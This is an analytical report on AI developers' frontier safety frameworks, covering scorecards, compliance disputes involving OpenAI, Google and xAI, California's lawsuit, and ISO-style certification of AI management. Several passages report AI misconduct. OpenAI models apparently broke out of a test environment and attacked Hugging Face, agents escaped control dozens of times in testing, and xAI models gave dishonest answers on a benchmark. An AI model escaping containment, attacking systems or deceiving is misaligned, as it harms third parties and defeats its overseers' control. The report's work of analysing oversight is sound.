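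### How the frameworks score

The most detailed scores are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026 by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, where 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well, with important gaps. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process.

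Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Low scores are partly to be expected, because the researchers took their criteria from industries that have had decades to develop their safety practices. They call the result an aspirational benchmark. It may be fairer to compare the frameworks with what AI companies have already committed to in writing. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

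Some of those commitments may have been easy to make, though. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. A company with less capable models can promise more because it faces less pressure to act on the promise.

METR uses a simpler method, recording which elements each framework contains. Its December 2025 comparison found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but SaferAI's researchers gave seven of them 0% for internal audit. METR also found mentions of evaluation timing in nine frameworks, while SaferAI's researchers gave seven of the twelve 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule. A promise to test "before deployment" can count as covering timing even though it doesn't set a schedule.

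The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent assessment and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The next table shows the five companies that both the institute and SaferAI's researchers assessed.

| Developer | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks |
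|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings nearly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute's four indicators have the same headings as SaferAI's four groups. Each of the seven experts could also weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute publishes only the average, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that they all agreed.

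### Where the frameworks are weakest

The companies say least about how much risk they accept. All twelve scored below 25% on this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and none combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of such harm it would tolerate.

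The capability thresholds mostly depend on qualitative words. In the passages METR collected, OpenAI's threshold for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, Microsoft's is "meaningful uplift", and Anthropic's was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. If novices with the model completed 20% more laboratory steps in a trial than novices without it, two auditors could disagree about whether that difference was meaningful.

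No company set a measurable standard for how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as a limit on how often users get around them. The frameworks contained even less on how companies would stop a model from escaping their control. The median score for those measures was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Some frameworks have become vaguer. The earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its framework. But Google DeepMind has widened its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment, which the Future of Life Institute lists as progress.

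### Does OpenAI's framework oblige it to do anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what a single framework makes people do. It uses a method sociologists developed for studying designed objects, which distinguishes what an object allows, encourages, requests and demands. For example, a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt requests it, and a car that won't start until the belt is fastened demands it.

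They applied this to Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and reached three conclusions:

- OpenAI requests tests for some of the dangers in three of the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and demands none.
- It encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities, because it removed that level from the framework.
- It allows its chief executive to reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results, or to decide without the group.

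The third conclusion is the strongest because OpenAI's text states it explicitly. The chief executive's decision doesn't need the board's prior approval, though the board can reverse it. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove the chief executive's power to override the group.

The other two conclusions are less convincing. The 24 categories include unfair discrimination and the welfare of AI systems, which a document about mass casualties has little reason to cover. Removing a level that triggered no safeguards seems to allow a release rather than encourage it.

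Coggins and colleagues' main claim, that the framework guarantees nothing, depends partly on a strict definition. They point out that the framework is only a PDF file, which anyone is physically able to ignore. By that standard, no company's published policy could demand anything, however strict. The law has also changed since they wrote, and a developer can now face a penalty in California for breaking its framework. But a penalty doesn't help when the chief executive uses a power that the framework grants, because doing so complies with the framework.

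OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model. It must first confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that overall risk would not "meaningfully" increase, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's. An auditor could easily check the announcement, but the judgment about overall risk would be much harder to check.

### What reading a text can't show

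People who score frameworks choose their criteria too. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta one point more than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's researchers attribute the difference to what each scorecard covers, since other scorecards also count safety research and reports on individual models. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, and some safeguards are harder to apply to such models. But its lack of a published framework would count against it under almost any criteria.

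Scorers can also have ties to the companies. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for all 780 marks, so anyone can check whether G42 deserved its score.

A high mark also doesn't mean that a commitment is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives marks for having a threshold but not for setting it at the right level.

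Finally, a company may do less than it writes down, or it may do more, perhaps because its lawyers want to keep promises to a minimum. A compliance audit could reveal that a company does less, but it would be less likely to reveal that it does more, since the auditor has no reason to look for good practices that the criteria don't mention.

How much the vagueness matters depends on what a framework is for. If it is meant to help a company's staff learn how to manage a new kind of risk, loose wording lets them change their approach as they learn more. SaferAI's researchers think current frameworks are better suited to this than to accountability, but California uses them for accountability.

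### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's high scores were for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is no longer in force. In that version, Anthropic made some unusually specific commitments, including a schedule of tests tied to elapsed time and computing power. A named officer oversaw the policy, and staff could report breaches anonymously.

In December 2025, Anthropic released the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document written for SB 53 that is thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and suggested that the law would require companies to spell out how they evaluate and reduce risks. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's detailed commitments are voluntary while its legally binding ones are vague. SaferAI's researchers don't make that accusation, but they scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two.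 Anthropic's 34% is therefore weak evidence about the document that the law most clearly binds it to.

One argument for keeping two documents is that penalties give a company a reason to promise less in the binding document, while a separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher. But the public then needs some other way to find out whether the company follows the voluntary policy.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

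In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety requirements. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If one careful developer stops and the others don't, the same dangerous models may still be built, and the developer that cared most may have less influence.

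Holden Karnofsky's reason was the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. When crossing a limit has severe consequences, that pressure can distort the test results. Suppose the biology quiz used by Alder, the invented developer, has 100 questions, and a model gets 64 clearly right, 26 clearly wrong and ten arguable. With a limit of 70, whoever marks the arguable answers knows that accepting seven of them will block the launch. The marker would find it easier to be honest if crossing the limit only meant that Alder had to publish an explanation.

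This is a good argument against attaching severe consequences to a vague test that the company grades itself. Removing the consequence would address the problem, but so would having an outsider grade the test, and that would keep the pause.

The old pledge also had an exception. Under version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. SaferAI's researchers gave the pause commitment 50%, the highest score any company received for such a commitment.

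Critics still see version 3.0 as a serious retreat. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse it and replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. The institute's reviewers say leading companies' retreats from their pledges have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Gallagher partly agrees with Kaplan, in that she thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. She would impose such requirements on every developer.

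SaferAI's researchers contrast Anthropic's extensive public reasoning about its changes with the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made without clear justification. Readers can assess Kaplan's and Karnofsky's arguments, but they can only guess at the reason for the change from "would" to "may".

### Which promises could an auditor check?

The next table sorts the contents of a typical framework by how easily an auditor could check them, with examples from versions in force in late 2025.

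| Part of the framework | Example | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Microsoft re-evaluates models at least every six months | Yes, from dated records |
| How to protect model weights | Amazon names the encryption standards it uses | Yes, by inspecting the systems |
| Who reviews the results | OpenAI's staff send a report to the Safety Advisory Group | Yes, from records, although the chief executive can overrule the group |
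| Numerical limits | xAI won't release a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Yes, if xAI specifies which models the limit covers and how to run the test |
| Limits in words | OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Only with expert judgment |
| How well safeguards must work | OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Only with expert judgment |
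| When to stop | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | No, because xAI complies either way |
| How much risk is acceptable | OpenAI defines severe harm but gives no probability | No, because there is nothing to compare the evidence with |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave ten of the twelve companies at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Some companies are also fairly concrete about security. The best score for measures to protect model weights was 74%, compared with 40% for measures against misuse. The researchers think security scored higher because security teams can borrow established methods from the rest of the computer industry.

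With a typical framework, then, an auditor could confirm that the right people saw the test results and, at some companies, that staff ran the tests on time and protected the model weights as promised. These checks are worth doing because a company that skips its tests can't know whether it has crossed a threshold. But most of the clauses on whether a dangerous model can be released either require expert judgment to assess or are impossible to violate.

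Outside experts could make that judgment, but all twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

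## What happened when developers were held to their own frameworks?

Published compliance audits are hard to find, so the best evidence of how well developers follow their frameworks comes from four public disputes in which outsiders compared a company's conduct with its framework. The first three began when The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, complained about OpenAI, Google and xAI. The fourth followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

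The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its claims need checking. OpenAI's own documents confirm most of what the group says about OpenAI. The cases against Google and xAI rest on Gallagher's account.

### OpenAI and the "ambiguous" safeguard

OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The precautions for this rating in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) include safeguards against misuse by outsiders and, "for large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment, where a model causes harm without anyone asking it to.

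On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. This was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model. OpenAI wasn't sure the model deserved the rating but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks.

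The safeguards in *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for software developers, deal with misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors divert suspicious traffic to a weaker model. OpenAI also monitored how its own staff used the model, but only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that this monitoring didn't prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it must show that its precautions are sufficient.

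OpenAI added a note saying it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Its spokesperson said that proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the framework's wording was ambiguous, and according to Gallagher, neither did Steven Adler or the blogger Zvi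 Mowshowitz. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The critics' reading fits the framework's text better, although OpenAI's isn't absurd. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can argue that the condition carries over because each safeguard is there to deal with the risk beside it. But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI may make when it argues that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. That suggests OpenAI can use a model's lack of autonomy to meet the requirement, by making the case in a Safeguards Report, but not to skip it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary from outside the company, treated cyber as the one category that triggers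 misalignment safeguards long before the dispute.

An auditor could have established the facts with little trouble, because OpenAI conceded the most important one. The finding would have depended on whose reading the auditor applied. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so the auditor could have asked whether anyone at the company had used the narrower reading before the release. If nobody had, the auditor should have reported a deviation and included OpenAI's explanation.

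A compliance audit would probably have missed a second weakness. OpenAI gave the model a High cyber rating because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy without a robust test for it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had never promised to assume a model had long-range autonomy when the evidence was weak, so an auditor couldn't have called this a breach.

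### Google and the updated Deep Think

According to Gallagher, Google commits in its Frontier Safety Framework to new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released the updated Deep Think, which scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a test of abstract reasoning.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had shown the launch to be safe. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card summarising its tests and limits. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on a new model, and that the public had access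 to an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing supports her inference but doesn't prove it.

The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, is about performance, and a gain that large seems clearly material, even though a reasoning score doesn't measure danger.

It is less clear that Google broke the promise. The passage she quotes commits Google to evaluating, but her group asked about publishing. If Google tested the new version before launch for the dangers its framework covers, it may have complied without telling anyone. If the "additional safety evaluations" were routine checks, such as whether the model produces offensive content, it did not comply. Which model it was also matters under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

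A compliance audit could have settled this dispute more easily than the other three. An auditor with access to Google's records could have established which model answered users on 12 February, which tests Google had run on it, and when. The public has only two short statements from a spokesperson.

The audit would have been less useful if the score had risen by only a few percentage points, because Google could have called the increase immaterial and an auditor without a definition of "material" would have had little basis for disagreeing. A compliance audit also would not have assessed whether Google's tests were any good.

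### xAI and the 50% limit

MASK is a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure makes statements that contradict what it otherwise treats as true. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK. Gallagher writes that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with such models, since they often act on their own. That is a good argument for a rule that covers them, but a compliance auditor would start with a narrower question, which is whether xAI had written down the exemption before the release. As Gallagher describes the limit, it had no exemption. An auditor who confirmed this would have to report a breach, and probably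 the plainest of the four cases.

Using a number didn't prevent a dispute. People disagreed about which models the 71.9% figure covered, though nobody seems to have contested the figure itself.

The later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, did better. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49% and calls this just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% is the share of dishonest answers. An auditor would record a pass, but a narrow one, like Alder's score of 69 against a limit of 70. The auditor should therefore ask to see every run of the test. It would also help to know whether xAI had trained the model on similar questions, which could improve the score without making the model more honest elsewhere.

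No compliance audit would object to the release of a model that gives dishonest answers nearly half the time, since xAI's limit allows it.

An auditor would also have noticed that xAI's framework was late. The first draft, from February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after xAI's own deadline. SB 53 wasn't in force in 2025, so neither the delay nor the release of Grok Code Fast 1 could have violated it.

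### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, the attack involved its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both of which had broken out of an isolated test environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

The critics said the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. They also said OpenAI hadn't taken the precautions that the lower High rating already required.

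#### Had the models reached "Critical"?

A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria, and Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said a plain reading supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. Nolan (2026) put the question to OpenAI for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, but the company didn't answer it and promised a technical report after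 finishing its review.

Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had exploited covered "all severity levels". But that phrase applies only to the first route. For the second, the dispute would be over whether the attack was "novel" and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target.

OpenAI settles such arguments itself. Its Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment" to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, and senior leadership can overrule the group. An auditor could check that the group had considered the July evidence and recorded its reasons. If the group had concluded that the models fell short of Critical, the auditor would have to either report compliance or replace the group's judgment with their own.

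In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discussed the attack and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The evidence about Astra came before the update, but an auditor couldn't have called that a breach, because OpenAI had only said what it expected and hadn't promised the update.

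#### Were the High safeguards in place?

OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. In February it had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston told Nolan that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". His claim fits OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which covers a series of actions sufficient to carry out something like a cyberattack "without being directed by a human". The attack came close to meeting that description.

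So even on OpenAI's narrower reading, the safeguards may have been required. OpenAI could still reply that a test isn't a "large-scale internal deployment", or that it only learned how autonomous the models were from the attack. An auditor would need to find out how widely OpenAI was using the models when the test began and what it knew then about their autonomy.

The auditor would find it harder to judge whether the test environment was secure enough. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards in its framework but warns against treating them as a "definitive checklist", so it could omit one without breaching the framework.

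#### Which framework should an auditor use?

In May 2026, between the two disputes, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI now keeps two documents, as Anthropic does. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach.

The highest cyber tier in the new document repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, but doesn't include an instruction to halt development. OpenAI instead says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it tailors precautions "as appropriate". The document covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

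An auditor using only this document would have had much less to compare with the events of July. The February dispute centred on the requirement for misalignment safeguards for a model rated High, and this document has no such requirement at its equivalent tier.

### What an audit would have caught

| Case | A compliance audit would catch | It would miss | Who interpreted the words |
|---|---|---|---|
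| GPT-5.3-Codex | Monitoring that fell short of the required safeguards, if the auditor rejected OpenAI's narrower reading | Weak evidence that the model lacked autonomy | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Deep Think | Missing or late tests of the version that Google released | Tests that are too weak to find dangerous abilities | Google, which decides what counts as "material" |
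| Grok models | The release of a model at 71.9%, unless xAI had already exempted coding models, and the late framework | A limit that permits 49% | xAI, which decided which models the limit covered |
| Hugging Face attack | Missing records of decisions, or missing misalignment safeguards if they were due | A poor judgment about the Critical level, or an insecure test environment that broke no written rule | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |

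Every entry in the second column assumes that the auditor sees the company's records, and two also assume that the auditor can reject the company's interpretation. An auditor who had to accept the company's interpretation would have passed both GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1.

Google's dispute concerned seven days in February. An annual audit might have reported on them months later, in time to correct the record but too late to keep an untested model from users.

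### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models securely when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Bonta says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) that these are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

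The suit makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. SB 53 isn't one of the grounds in the caption, and Bonta doesn't mention it in the complaint's opening paragraphs. A breach of SB 53 could still support the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to prove one.

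In those paragraphs, Bonta uses the allegation about internal policies for a different purpose, to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. If he can prove that OpenAI told customers one thing and did another, he may not have to show, as an auditor would, which document was its legal framework or what "Critical" means. The "internal policies" could also include security rules that OpenAI never published.

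The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it might instead count the number of people misled. The other remedies could cost OpenAI more. Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

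OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Bonta disputes that OpenAI was transparent, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

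Other companies may well have the same problem, but that wouldn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing. As of 17 November 2026, no court had ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins the order he is seeking, OpenAI will have to meet monitoring and containment requirements that it can't reinterpret or rewrite on its own.

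## How does management-system certification audit a firm against its own policies?

In management-system certification, an independent certifier checks that a firm has the procedures a standard requires and follows its own policies. The standard mostly leaves the firm to decide how ambitious those policies are. Auditors have checked environmental policies this way since the 1990s.

### What ISO 14001 fixes and what the firm fixes

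ISO 14001 is the standard for environmental management. Suppose an invented paint factory loses 500 tonnes of solvent to the air each year and wants a certificate. It would:

1. decide which sites and activities its management system covers
2. write an environmental policy
3. list the ways it affects the environment and decide which are significant
4. set objectives, such as losing 2% less solvent within three years
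5. assign people and controls to meet them, such as lids on the mixing tanks
6. measure the results, audit itself and have its top managers review the system

ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2015) divides the decisions as follows:

| Element | What the standard fixes | What the firm fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The firm must document it and include everything inside it | The boundaries |
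| Policy | Commitments to protect the environment, meet legal and other obligations, and keep improving | Any further commitments |
| Significant effects | The firm must use documented criteria | The criteria |
| Objectives | They must fit the policy and be measurable where practicable | The objectives and targets |
| Legal compliance | The firm must know its obligations and check whether it meets them | How often it checks |
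| Self-review | Internal audits and management reviews | How often and by what methods |

ISO states that two organisations with similar activities can have different performance goals and both conform. A second paint factory could aim to cut its losses by 20%, and its certificate would look the same as the first factory's. A firm that misses a target doesn't automatically lose its certificate, although its managers have to consider whether to act.

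The commitment to improve is also less strict than it sounds, because a firm need not improve in every area at once or without interruption. A new edition replaced the 2015 one in April 2026, but the changes listed in the British version, BSI's *Environmental management systems* (2026), are mainly clarifications and updates to match ISO's other management standards.

The commitment to obey the law matters more. If the factory's permit limits its solvent losses to 450 tonnes, it can't avoid that limit by writing a weak objective. Environmental law supplies some of the performance levels that ISO 14001 leaves out.

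### How the certifier checks

ISO writes the standard but leaves certification to *certification bodies*, which follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces many of that standard's rules in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier mainly reads documents and decides whether the firm is ready. In stage 2, the certifier uses interviews, observation and records to examine what the firm does. The certifier returns at least once a year, and the firm needs a full new audit before the three-year certificate expires.

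The certifier must audit the firm against both the standard and the firm's own documentation. If the factory's procedure requires staff to check the tank lids every morning and the log has gaps, the certifier can record a *nonconformity*, a failure to meet a requirement, even though ISO 14001 doesn't mention lids. Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the firm has fixed any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept the firm's plan for fixing it.

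Some rules protect the certifier's independence. The person who decides on the certificate can't be one of the auditors, and the auditors can't recommend specific solutions, since they might later have to audit their own advice. The certifier must also agree on dates with the firm in advance and let it object to particular auditors. Short-notice or unannounced audits are for special circumstances, such as complaints, major changes or a suspended certificate.

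An *accreditation body* assesses whether the certifier is competent and follows the rules, and its staff may watch an audit. According to IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 14001*, accreditation is optional, so a certificate can come from a certifier that no such body oversees.

IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, and ISO say that an accredited certificate gives confidence that an organisation can meet its own environmental policy. They say it doesn't show that the organisation performs as well as it could, that it never breaks the law, or that it can prevent accidents. Finding out whether certified firms pollute less requires studies of their performance.

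### ISO/IEC 42001, the version for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same method to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. They must write an AI policy, set objectives, audit themselves and review the results. They must also assess the risks from their AI, decide how to treat them, and assess the impact of their systems on people and society. NIST, the US standards institute, lists separate clauses for each of these requirements in its comparison of the standard with its own guidance on AI risk.

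An annex to the standard lists reference controls. *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, a commercial guide, counts 38 under nine objectives, which cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, system development, data, transparency, responsible use and relationships with other companies. None of the nine is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

A firm doesn't have to adopt every control. It decides which ones it needs and records its choices in a *statement of applicability*, with a reason for each exclusion. If Alder, the invented developer with the biology quiz, wanted to drop the control on impact assessments, it would have to write down why the control doesn't apply, and the certifier would read the explanation.

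The list gives the audit an independent standard, because Alder didn't write it. But the list only sets which subjects Alder has to consider, and Alder's own risk assessment determines how much it has to do about each. If Alder rates the danger of biological misuse as low, its multiple-choice quiz may look like more than enough.

The certifier can challenge some of this. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, the certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the firm "based on the risk assessment, has identified the necessary controls". A certifier who found that Alder had left biology out could refuse the certificate. That goes beyond checking whether Alder keeps its promises, but it falls well short of an adequacy review because the certifier has no outside measure of how much risk Alder may accept.

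### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to add requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Stage 2 of the audit must confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures", as well as that the system works. Most of the other additions concern the certifier:

- It can't advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it can't do their internal audits under another name.
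- Each auditor needs university-level education or training, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI.
- The audit team must be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed.
- Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code. If it can't audit properly without that material, the audit can't go ahead.
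- The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and state that it doesn't authorise the firm to label its products.

The last rule guards against the misunderstanding that arose over SAS 70 reports, which companies advertised as certificates. Naming the version also prevents Alder from quietly switching to a statement with more exclusions while still citing the old certificate.

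The experience requirement is less reassuring. Someone who spent four years in corporate IT and one on a customer-service chatbot could meet it, but probably couldn't judge Alder's biology quiz. Certifiers have to match the team's skills to the client's technology and can bring in technical experts, so a good certifier would find a biologist, though the rules don't specifically require one.

A company that wants a product certificate needs a different scheme. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2025) treats product certification and management-system certification as separate, but allows a product certifier to reuse the results of a management-system audit.

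### Which AI developers have certificates

Anthropic received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first leading AI labs to do so. The certifier was Schellman, which the US accreditation body ANAB oversees. The final rules for AI certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out six months after the certificate, so Schellman did the original audit before they existed.

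Anthropic (2025) didn't quote the certificate's scope in its announcement, but made the certificate available through its online Trust Center. A help article on its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, also lists the certificate and refers readers elsewhere for consumer products like the free version of Claude. This suggests that the certificate mainly covers what Anthropic sells to businesses, though a help article isn't enough to establish the exact scope.

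Salesforce, which sells business software, names "Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI" in the title of its certification page, *ISO 42001:2023*. Readers can at least see that the certificate doesn't cover everything the company does with AI.

Public registries can be even less informative. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard and gives a date, but no scope, exclusions or findings. The audit report goes to the client, and the certifier has to keep it confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure or the law requires it.

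Anthropic called its certificate "independent validation" that it had implemented "a comprehensive framework" for managing potential risks from its AI systems. This claim is about its management system, which is what the certifier, Schellman, examined. But the same announcement mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as earlier work that the certificate builds on, and a hurried reader could conclude that Schellman had audited that policy. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its own doesn't establish whether a company followed its safety framework, whether the framework's thresholds are sensible, or whether a particular model is dangerous.

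Certification also doesn't prevent a company from weakening its commitments. In February 2026, about a year into its certificate's three-year term, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. A certified firm must tell its certifier about major changes to its management system, which the certifier may review. But the firm can replace an objective with a weaker one and stay certified, as long as the new one fits its policy and the standard's other requirements.

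### The breast implants that passed

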